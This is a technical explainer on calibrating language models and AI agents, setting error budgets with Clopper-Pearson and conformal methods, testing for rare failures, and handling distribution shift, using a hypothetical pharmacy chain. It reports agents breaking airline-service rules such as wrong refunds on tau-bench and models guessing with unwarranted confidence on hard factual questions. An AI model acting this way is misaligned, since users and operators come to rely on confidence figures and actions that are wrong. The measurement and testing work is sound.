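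Hu and Wu's main theorem covers a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Their algorithm guarantees that after T forecasts the expected calibration decision loss is at most proportional to log T/√T, even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's strategy picks the outcomes. Earlier work shows that no algorithm can guarantee that expected calibration error shrinks faster than T^−0.472, which is only slightly slower. If the constants in front of the two rates were equal, the bound on decision loss would drop below the one on calibration error only after more than 10^80 forecasts. The result seems more important as proof that harm to users is a different quantity from calibration error than as a practical improvement. The guarantee also requires prompt feedback, which a pharmacy often doesn't get.

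### How 15 models scored

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured how good such scores are in practice. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents on two benchmarks. The first was a set of 165 GAIA questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

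Their twelve metrics fall into four groups. Four measure consistency when an agent repeats a task, and the protocol specifies five runs of each task. Three measure robustness to faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Three more are calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. The last two measure how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists the same 15 models, the newest from May 2026, and describes fixes made since the first version of the paper. The original consistency formula gave a zero to every task on which an agent's results varied at all, so older consistency figures are too low. Agents could also find the GAIA answers in a stored file or on websites that copied the benchmark, until the researchers blocked both.

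In the table below, the Gemini figures come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. The GPT-5.5 figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, *Agent* page and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, is included for contrast, with figures from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Higher is better in every column, and calibration is 1 minus the expected calibration error.

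| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination (AUROC) | Outcome consistency | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 63% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 80% | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82% | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
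| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 81% | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 21% | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

Rabanser and colleagues find that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Some of that improvement may come from higher accuracy. An agent that reported 100% confidence after every task would have a calibration score equal to its accuracy and a discrimination of 0.50, and Gemini 3.5 Flash comes very close to this pattern on τ-bench. If its confidence is near 100% on every task, a user with λ at 8 would accept everything and lose about 0.7 per task on average, while a user with λ at 1 would gain about 0.6. GPT-5.5's calibration on GAIA is more impressive because it is 25 points above its accuracy. The best calibration score on GAIA is 0.97, from a model that is right 69% of the time.

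Discrimination has improved less evenly. On τ-bench it has generally risen, and for OpenAI's models it rose from 0.57 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. On GAIA it has stagnated, and some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The paper also reports that on τ-bench most models' confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks they got right from the ones they got wrong, and that only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 can raise their accuracy even modestly by skipping the tasks they rate lowest. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's 0.72, but with 26 tasks, neither finding is strong evidence.

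Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36 on that task, while one that always fails scores 1, the maximum. So the least accurate model on GAIA, which is right 13% of the time, has a consistency of 0.84, tied for the highest on that benchmark. This suggests that treating agreement between repeated runs as confidence can be misleading, but the evidence is limited because the metric compares only success and failure, so five different wrong answers also count as consistent.

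The paper's main claim is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. On the dashboard, average accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 models, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the two scales aren't really comparable. A third of the reliability score is robustness, which compares each model with its own normal performance. Even the least accurate model gets 0.92 for robustness, so the total had little room to rise. The separate scores for discrimination and consistency are better evidence of a lag.

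Rabanser and colleagues keep harm out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. They had GPT-4o look for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount, and rate the harm. The worst violation in a run counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the harm score is 1 minus the average over the runs with a violation. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 6%. GPT-5.5's violations were about ten times rarer but not much milder, with an average severity of 0.6 compared with 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku, though GPT-5.5's average comes from fewer than ten runs. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, which doesn't fit that average very well.

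These weights also make the worst violation count only four times as much as the mildest. That may be reasonable for airline refunds, but a pharmacy would need a much wider range, because a fatal drug combination is far more than four times as bad as an unnecessary call to the pharmacist.

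## Answering only within an error budget, and the testing this takes

A pharmacy chain can use its dispensing machine's confidence figures without assuming they are accurate. It can have people mark a batch of answers right or wrong, then measure the error rate among answers above each confidence level. It can then let the machine act only above a level where that rate is low enough. This is *selective prediction*, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers, and the *error budget* is the highest error rate allowed among those answers for a class of decisions.

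Raising the cut-off usually lowers both the error rate and the coverage. Plotting one against the other for every possible cut-off gives a risk-coverage curve, whose shape depends only on discrimination. System A gave every answer the same figure, so its curve is a single point. System B's curve reaches 90% coverage with no errors.

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 when a character-reading machine should reject a character instead of guessing it, and in 1970 he derived the trade-off between errors and rejections. El-Yaniv and Wiener formalized the idea in its modern form in 2010. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, reports that current methods typically estimate confidence and abstain below a threshold, and that this handles some questions badly, such as those that nobody could answer.

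### From an error budget to a cut-off

Suppose the pharmacy chain has an error budget of 5% and a calibration set of 1,000 marked answers about drug pairs. It tries several cut-offs on this set.

| Cut-off | Answered | Errors | Error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 95% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 750 | 34 | 4.5% | 6.0% |
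| none | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% | 13.8% |

The last column is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound (1934), the true error rate at which a sample would contain so few errors only 5% of the time. For example, if the machine were wrong in 4.8% of the answers above the 90% cut-off, a sample of 600 would have 20 errors or fewer about once in 20 tries. The algorithm picks the loosest cut-off whose upper bound is within the budget. Here that is the 90% cut-off, which has a coverage of 60%. The algorithm rejects the 80% cut-off because the sample is too small to rule out a true error rate of 6%, even though the observed rate of 4.5% is within the budget.

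In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) ran this algorithm on three small models, using a grid of 100 cut-offs and an error budget of 10%. The models answered multiple-choice questions from school science tests, about 586 of which served as the calibration set.

| Model | Error rate answering everything | Coverage at a 10% budget | Error rate among answered |
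|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 85% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 70% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 29% | 5% |

Gemma is wrong only slightly more often than Llama, but it answers fewer than half as many questions. It spreads its probability over several options even when its answer is right, so its score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well.

The bound should fail at most 5% of the time, but when Salem and colleagues repeated the experiment on 500 random splits of the questions, the error rate exceeded the budget in 9% to 11% of them. They attribute this to the small calibration set. The search probably contributes too, because the bound is valid for one cut-off chosen in advance, and picking the loosest of 100 that passes favors cut-offs whose calibration error was low by chance. Some of the excess may also be due to chance in the test halves, which were no larger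 than the calibration sets. One remedy is to start at the strictest cut-off that has a reasonable number of answers, loosen it one step at a time, and stop at the first failure. This search can select a cut-off whose true error rate exceeds the budget only if the first such cut-off it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

There is another problem with taking the loosest cut-off that passes, which is that it gives the most coverage but not necessarily the most benefit. Suppose a right answer gains 1, a wrong one loses 19 and abstaining is worth 0, so that the decision threshold is 95%. In the first table, the 90% cut-off gives 580 right answers and 20 wrong ones, for a total of 200. The 95% cut-off gives 392 right and 8 wrong, for a total of 240. The 200 extra answers are wrong 6% of the time, so acting on them loses more than it gains, and the better answers hide this in the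 average. A system that used up its whole 5% budget would do no better than one that never answered. So a deployer that knows its penalty ratio should treat the budget as a ceiling and choose the cut-off by the decision threshold. (Twelve errors in 200 answers is weak evidence that the true rate is above 5%, so a real deployer would want more data before giving up those answers.)

### What conformal risk control promises

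Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a related method, *conformal risk control*, in a 2024 paper of that name. Salem and colleagues also use the name for the Clopper-Pearson procedure, but the original method instead guarantees that the average loss on a new case is within the budget, with the average taken over both the new case and the random draw of the calibration set. In its basic form, the method requires a loss that never falls as the cut-off loosens. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer meets this condition. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% budget, the method allows up to 49 wrong answers, so a machine that answered only 98 questions and got half of them wrong would pass.

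A deployer usually cares about the error rate among answered cases, which can go up or down as the cut-off loosens. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) handles this with a running total. With a 5% budget, each right answer above the cut-off subtracts 0.05 and each wrong one adds 0.95. A cut-off passes if the total is −1 or lower, and the margin of 1 covers the most one new case could add. In the pharmacy's table, the 80% cut-off has 716 right answers and 34 wrong ones, which gives −35.8 + 32.3 = −3.5. It therefore passes, with 75% coverage, compared with 60% under Clopper-Pearson.

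The conformal rule gets its extra coverage by giving a weaker guarantee. Suppose many pharmacy chains each mark their own 1,000 answers and set their own cut-offs. Under the conformal rule, at most 5% of the answers the chains act on are wrong overall, but one chain's error rate may be 4% and another's 6%. Under Clopper-Pearson, with a valid search, at most one chain in 20 has an error rate above 5%. The Clopper-Pearson guarantee seems clearly better for a single chain whose errors can poison people, since other chains' lower error rates don't help its patients. The conformal rule suits someone who sets many cut-offs and can let the error rates average out, such as a company that uses models to grade thousands of batches of text.

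Both guarantees cover the error rate across many answers, not the chance that a particular answer is wrong. Suppose that 500 of the 600 answers above the 90% cut-off concern adults, with 5 errors, and 100 concern children, with 15. The overall error rate is 3.3%, but for children it is 15%. The chain can set a separate cut-off for each group, but this requires enough marked answers in each and usually reduces coverage. When Salem and colleagues set separate cut-offs for easy, medium and hard questions, Qwen's coverage fell from 85% to 48% and Gemma's from 29% to 8%. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average within each group, and both kinds of guarantee no longer hold if the new cases differ from the marked ones.

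### One model with several cut-offs

A deployer can use one model and one score, with a separate cut-off for each class of decision. With the pharmacy's 1,000 marked answers, a class with a 15% error budget, perhaps students' essays, needs no cut-off. A class with a 5% budget gets the 90% cut-off, so its users see an answer to 60% of their questions. For a class with a 0.1% budget, no cut-off passes. Even if all 200 answers above 99% had been right, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 1.5%. The deployer also has to know which class each request belongs to, and each extra cut-off raises the risk that at least one class exceeds its budget. If three cut-offs each have a 5% chance of exceeding their budgets, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 15%.

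The strictest class can greatly reduce coverage. Badshah and colleagues had models judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and set a cut-off for each of five error budgets. Coverage on MT-Bench, a collection of such comparisons, was as follows.

| Error budget | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 7% |
| 10% | 25% | 54% |
| 15% | 56% | 79% |
| 20% | 80% | 95% |
| 25% | 99% | 100% |

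The larger model is wrong about a quarter of the time when it judges every case. To cut its error rate to 10%, it has to leave almost half the cases unjudged, and at 5% it judges very few. These are older models tested on a task where people disagree, so the numbers won't apply to drug questions. But coverage probably falls steeply under strict error limits on other tasks too, because a few confident mistakes are enough to exceed a small error budget.

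A better score can recover some of the coverage. At a 10% error budget, the Qwen model covers 25% of the comparisons with this method. It covered only 10% when Badshah and colleagues used the cut-off that looked right on the calibration set, and that simpler version also went over budget, with 12% errors. The two versions used different scores, which would explain the gain in coverage, since with the same score the guarantee's safety margin could only tighten the cut-off. The better score is computed by showing the model each pair of replies in both orders and averaging the results, so a model that picks whichever reply comes first ends up near 50% confidence.

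*CAP* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy that picks a risk level for each input, then gives one answer, a set of possible answers, or none. This may work well when questions differ in difficulty. But the policy learns from a measure of how useful each result is, so someone still has to decide how much a mistake should lower that measure.

### How many trials a budget takes

If a system is wrong with probability p on each case, the chance that n independent trials contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n trials without an error. Thirty such trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 10%.

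| Error budget | Trials needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

The 3,000 test questions must be ones the machine answers, so if it abstains on half, the deployer has to ask it 6,000. A pharmacist needs to mark only the answers, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. The pharmacist's error rate also has to be lower than the error budget. Wrongly marking one right answer in 1,000 as an error produces about three false errors in 3,000 answers, which is enough to fail a machine that made no errors. Asking 3,000 questions about the same 50 drugs also provides much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials, because one missing fact can affect many of the answers.

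A system that only just meets its error budget will almost always fail the test. If the budget is 1 in 1,000 and the true error rate is 1 in 2,000, the system has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A larger test that allows some errors passes good systems more often. With about 17,000 trials and up to ten errors allowed, the system with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 passes about three times in four.

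The deployer has to choose the size of the test beforehand. Suppose they plan for 3,000 trials but, if one error turns up, extend the test to 4,700 and pass the system if there isn't another. A system whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass nearly 8% of the time, not 5%. Extending the test again after each new error would raise that figure further.

### What aviation and industry ask for

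Engineers in other fields work with much smaller failure rates. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), a catastrophic failure in a large aircraft's systems should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four levels. For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shut-off, the limit is one failure in 10 demands at level 1 and one in 10,000 at level 4.

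| Requirement | Highest failure rate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 30 demands |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| FAA, major failure | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| FAA, hazardous failure | 1 in 10 million flight hours | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| FAA, catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

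These targets don't transfer directly to language models, because most wrong answers are not catastrophes and a rate per hour isn't comparable with a rate per answer. But nobody establishes such rates by testing the finished product. Aircraft makers measure how often parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together. For software, regulators rely on how rigorously people developed and checked it, not on a measured failure rate. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing can't establish these rates for software at all. A language model's reliability is even harder to establish in one respect, because its developer can't inspect the model line by line against a specification.

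### Estimating failures too rare to see

Every way of getting by with fewer trials replaces them with an assumption. The simplest is to split the system into layers. If 300 clean trials show that the model's error rate is below 1 in 100, and 300 more show that a pharmacist misses fewer than 1 in 100 of its errors, then fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers are wrong and get past her. Testing the pair directly would take 30,000 clean trials. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%.)

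But the second test needs 300 of the model's errors, and a model that is wrong once in 100 answers takes 30,000 questions to produce them. The saving appears only if someone plants the errors and the planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones, which is doubtful because a model's mistakes are often plausible. Replacing the pharmacist with a second model makes the problem worse, because two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to running several separately written programs side by side. The benefit depends on the programs failing independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm that at such low failure rates.

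In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the model was to fail on each question, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it failed. These estimates can be informative even when the model never fails. For a pair of drugs known to be dangerous, a developer could measure the probability that the model writes "safe", even if it is one in a million. The largest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of questions increases, so the researchers fit the pattern on a small set and extrapolate it. Their forecasts remained accurate for up to 1,000 times more questions than they had tested.

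The method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data, that users' questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, and that the developer can specify a failure in advance. The first assumption is the most worrying for drug questions. If a model gives a false answer with high confidence about one rare drug but is reliable on everything else, a small test that omits that drug will show no sign of the problem from which to extrapolate.

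In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton studied small models whose inputs came from a precisely defined distribution. Their best method, importance sampling, beat plain random sampling. It searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for having favored them. A pharmacy couldn't make this correction exactly, because it doesn't know exactly how likely its customers are to ask each question.

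For an error budget of 1 in 1,000, marking 3,000 answers is expensive but feasible, and probably a better use of money than a clever estimate. Below about 1 in 10,000, most deployers will have to rely on layers or extrapolation, and they should publish the assumption with the estimated error rate.

### How often current models guess

A chatbot that declines some questions is already using selective prediction, with a cut-off that its developer built in through training. One current test of this cut-off, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks factual questions in fields such as business, law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the correct answer. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

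The rates vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), also from Artificial Analysis, gives late October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

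These hallucination rates leave right answers out of the denominator, so they differ from the error rates that a deployer budgets for. A model that knew 98% of the answers and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a hallucination rate of 100%, but only 2% of its answers would be wrong. The questions are also unusually hard, because version 1.1 dropped those that had become too easy. All the models should therefore make fewer mistakes on everyday questions.

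For three of the models, the published figures are enough to work out the error rate among answered questions. The test's net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100, with no penalty for declining. The last column recalculates it with a penalty ratio of 8. (The numbers are approximate, and they count partial answers as abstentions.)

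| Model | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answered | Net score | Score with λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 31 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 7% | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 21% | 48 | −73 |

The net score uses a penalty ratio of 1, meaning a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so it rewards a model for answering whenever its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. That is a sensible rule for the student, and by it Gemini 4 Carbon is the best of the three and Claude Opus 5.5 is second. Above a ratio of about 4, Gemini 4 Argon overtakes Carbon, even though it gets fewer questions right. At a ratio of 8, someone who acted on every answer Claude Opus 5.5 gave in this test would do much worse than someone who never asked it anything.

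## Why reliability measured on one set of cases may not hold on another

The pharmacy chain's 90% cut-off keeps errors within the 5% budget only on questions like the 1,000 it marked. Above that cut-off, the system got 15 of 100 answers about children wrong, compared with 5 of 500 about adults. If the chain opens a branch in a hospital where half the answered questions concern children, the expected error rate rises from 3.3% to 8%, even though the model and the cut-off are the same.

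### Three ways the cases can change

Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of cases changes but the system is right as often as before within each kind of case. The chain can correct for it by weighting each old answer by how common its kind of case is at the hospital, divided by how common it was in the test. Adults made up five sixths of the test but are half of the hospital's cases, so each answer about an adult gets a weight of 0.6 and each answer about a child gets a weight of 3. The 5 errors about adults then count as 3 and the 15 about children as 45, which makes 48 in 600, or 8%. Nobody has to mark new answers, but the chain has to know the hospital's mix of cases, and its old sample has to contain every kind of case the hospital sees. After reweighting, the 600 answers carry about as much information as 333 unweighted ones.

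In *label shift*, the share of right answers changes, but the spread of confidence figures among right answers stays the same, as does the spread among wrong ones. Suppose 90% of the system's answers are right at the chain's shops, and it gives high confidence to 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The odds that a high-confidence answer is right are 9 × (80/20) = 36 to 1, or 97%. At a specialist clinic where only 60% of answers are right, the odds are 1.5 × (80/20) = 6 to 1, or 86%. To make this correction, the clinic needs to know the 60%, which it can estimate without checking any answers. If 56% of its answers come with high confidence, the share of right answers s must satisfy 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.56, so s is 60%. The estimate is wrong if the 80% and 20% no longer hold at the clinic.

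In *concept shift*, the relation between the question and the right answer changes. Suppose a regulator discovers that two drugs long considered safe to take together disturb the heartbeat. Customers ask the same questions and the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, but some of those answers are now wrong. Reweighting can't help, because the marks on the old answers are out of date.

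Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that no method can estimate reliability in a new setting without either marked answers from that setting or assumptions about what stayed the same. For example, two hospitals might ask an AI only one kind of question, the same at both, and get right answers 25% of the time at one and 75% at the other. A method with neither marked answers nor such assumptions can't tell the hospitals apart, so it must report the same confidence at both and will be off by at least 25 percentage points at one of them.

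They also tested the corrections on model judges, which are language models that score whether another model's answer is right. They built artificial data sets from real judges' scores so that they knew which kind of shift had occurred. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| What changed | Recalibrated on old cases only | With an estimated correction | With a perfect correction |
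|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Share of right answers | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Relation between score and correctness | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of task | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

The shift in the first row was deliberately strong so that weighting would matter. Under a milder change of mix, weighting made almost no difference. The last row matters most to a deployer because it covers real moves between tasks such as arithmetic, summarizing and writing code. Reweighting did not help there because the wording of the old and new questions barely overlapped. In 49% of these moves, the label-shift correction left the scores less accurate than the judges' raw confidence.

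### Cut-offs on new cases

Salem and colleagues tested whether an error budget holds when the mix of questions changes. They set a single cut-off with a 10% budget on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then applied it to a set in which half the questions were hard and only 17% were easy. The error rate exceeded the budget in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B, compared with 9% to 11% when the mix stayed the same. Qwen's average error rate was still 9.9%, so the shift left almost no safety margin but didn't push the average over the budget.

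The design made failure somewhat more likely, because cases counted as "hard" when the model's own confidence was low, and the cut-off used that same confidence. When the researchers defined difficulty by another model's confidence, the failure rates were 31% for Qwen, 36% for Llama and 39% for Gemma. The problem therefore seems real, though 47% is probably too high for a typical case.

Moving a cut-off to a different question set can make a system answer far fewer questions, or none. When Salem and colleagues set cut-offs on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and applied them to easier science questions, Llama answered 29% of the science questions, compared with 70% under a cut-off set on those questions, and Qwen and Gemma answered none. Moving a cut-off from easy to hard questions is more dangerous. With a cut-off set on easy questions, Qwen had a 23% error rate on hard ones,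 where difficulty was again defined by another model's confidence.

Badshah and colleagues found the same asymmetry with SCOPE, their method for setting cut-offs for models that judge pairs of chatbot replies. They set a cut-off with a 10% error limit on RewardBench, where the judging is fairly easy, and applied it to two harder collections. These are the resulting error rates.

| Judge | RewardBench | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
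|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.9% | 18.3% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.8% | 19.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.8% | 18.9% | 17.1% |

The smallest model did best when the cut-offs set on RewardBench were applied to Chatbot Arena, because it had needed a strict cut-off that left it judging only 59% of RewardBench pairs. Qwen2.5-32B was right on 89% of RewardBench pairs, so its cut-off had to exclude hardly any of them. On Chatbot Arena, where it was right on only 79%, the same cut-off let through 98% of its judgments and nearly all of its mistakes.

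In the other direction, cut-offs from the harder collections gave error rates of 3.5% to 6.7% on RewardBench, but many answers were lost. Badshah and colleagues say that cut-offs transfer well between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are about equally difficult. That is mostly true, but three of the four judges exceeded the allowed error rate when a cut-off moved from Chatbot Arena to MT-Bench, and one reached 12.2%.

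### Confidence scores on new cases

A confidence score can fail in the same way before anyone sets a cut-off. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison, on image and text classifiers, of methods for estimating uncertainty when the data differ from the training data. Later papers cite it for the finding that calibration commonly gets worse when the data change. Researchers still run such tests on corrupted photographs. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) does so, and also tunes a language model on one set of questions and tests it on three others.

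The newer results are mixed. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes, small predictors that estimate confidence from a model's internal activity, carried over reasonably well to new question sets in the same domain. They carried over less consistently to new domains, for example from factual questions to mathematics. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a model that learned to estimate its confidence on one set of trivia questions had a calibration error of 0.067 on another, compared with 0.085 after standard training. This is a fairly easy test because both sets are trivia.

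Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. They trained the first figure to match the success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second to match whether that particular answer was right. All the training questions were mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table gives the calibration error (ECE) of the second figure, with the share of right answers in parentheses.

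| Model | Mathematics | GPQA (graduate science) | TriviaQA | SimpleQA (obscure facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.028 (78%) | 0.093 (38%) | 0.082 (63%) | 0.296 (5%) |
| 30B | 0.022 (82%) | 0.025 (58%) | 0.111 (57%) | 0.399 (5%) |

The larger model's calibration carried over to GPQA almost perfectly, even though it got far more questions wrong there, because its confidence fell along with its accuracy. On SimpleQA, it was poorly calibrated. If the model was overconfident throughout, its confidence averaged about 45% on answers that were right 5% of the time. The same model was much worse before this training, with a calibration error of 0.887.

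The researchers also swapped the two training targets. On mathematics, the swapped version of the 7B model was slightly better calibrated, at 0.024. On TriviaQA it was clearly worse, at 0.128, and on SimpleQA it reached 0.529. A developer who tested only on mathematics would have had little reason to avoid the swapped version.

Recalibrating a model on one set of questions can make its confidence less accurate on another. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, adjusted models' confidence according to how often two answers to the same question agreed, a method that doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. The adjustment cut the average calibration error on mathematics from 0.102 to 0.045 when applied to the probabilities of the answer's text. When they fitted it on one mathematics set and used it on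 another, the error was 0.140, compared with 0.101 without adjustment. A second version, which learned a new score from the models' internal activity, transferred better, with an error of 0.095.

Simpler adjustments may hold up better on new tasks. In Afrin and Shihab's main experiment, with eight small judges and 448 moves between tasks, temperature scaling left the scores worse than the raw confidence in 13% of moves. It has one setting, which pulls every figure toward 50% or pushes it away. Platt scaling adds a second setting that shifts all the figures up or down, and it made the scores worse in 34% of moves. The second setting probably reflects how often answers were right on the old task, which is one of the things that changes between tasks. Each test had only 24 questions, so the averages are much more informative than any single move.

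Comparing accuracy in the old and new settings may not reveal a calibration problem. Afrin and Shihab found only a weak correlation of 0.25 between the accuracy gap and the effect of Platt scaling, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The correlation dropped to 0.09 when the judges scored a different model's answers. The GPQA result helps explain this, since accuracy can fall a lot while calibration survives. Calibration can also fail while accuracy stays the same. Suppose half the answers have 25% confidence and half have 75%, and each group is right as often as its confidence implies. If the two groups' accuracy rates swap, half of all answers are still right, but the confidence scores are now wrong.

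Reliability measured on some models may also not hold on another. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, audited a predictor that uses the record of a coding agent's unfinished run to forecast whether the run will succeed. The predictor was trained on nine agents and tested on a tenth, with each of the ten agents held out in turn. On average, its confidence in success was only 2 percentage points too high. For GPT-5 mini it was 19 points too high, with 97% confidence in runs that succeeded 78% of the time. Correcting for that agent's actual success rate, as one would for label shift, still left a gap of 14 points.

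### What the repairs cost

If the chain sets one cut-off for adults and another for children, a change in the proportion of adults to children no longer puts it over budget. In the test with extra hard questions, separate cut-offs for easy, medium and hard questions kept Qwen and Llama within budget in every trial, though Gemma still exceeded it in 11%. Salem and colleagues' own method, HG-CRC, adds a hierarchy of groups. It starts with the cut-off for the most specific group with enough data, and if that cut-off rejects the case, it tries the one for a broader group. It also divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among all the groups, so the guarantee covers them together.

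This takes a lot of marking. With a 1% budget, ten groups that share the 5% need 528 error-free answers each, or 5,280 in total, compared with 299 for a single group. The system also answers fewer questions, which seems to account for most of the benefit. When Salem and colleagues made a single cut-off strict enough to match HG-CRC's coverage, it protected the groups about as well as HG-CRC did. But a deployer wouldn't know how strict to make the cut-off without measuring the groups first.

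Afrin and Shihab got their best results by marking 16 answers from the new task and fitting the temperature to those, which did harm in only 9% of moves to a new task. Sixteen answers can be enough to improve a confidence score, but they are too few to show that an error budget holds. Salem and colleagues moved Llama from MMLU-Pro to the science questions and, using only new marked answers, found that with 25 of them it answered no questions, because even a perfect score on 25 leaves an upper bound of 11% on the error rate. It answered 28% of the questions with 50 marked answers, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. At five minutes each, 50 answers take about four hours to mark and 500 take about 42. Adding the old marked answers from MMLU-Pro to the 500 new ones reduced the share of questions answered from 70% to 42%.

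The easiest kind of monitoring tracks the mix of questions and how often the system answers. This can reveal a surge in questions about children, but it would not have revealed the failure of Qwen2.5-32B, which answered 98% of cases both before and after its error rate doubled. To detect that kind of failure, the chain has to mark new answers. Suppose the true error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chain has to mark about 180 answers, which takes 15 hours. If the rate doubles from 1 in 1,000, it has to mark about 9,000, which takes 750 hours, and the system keeps making mistakes in the meantime.

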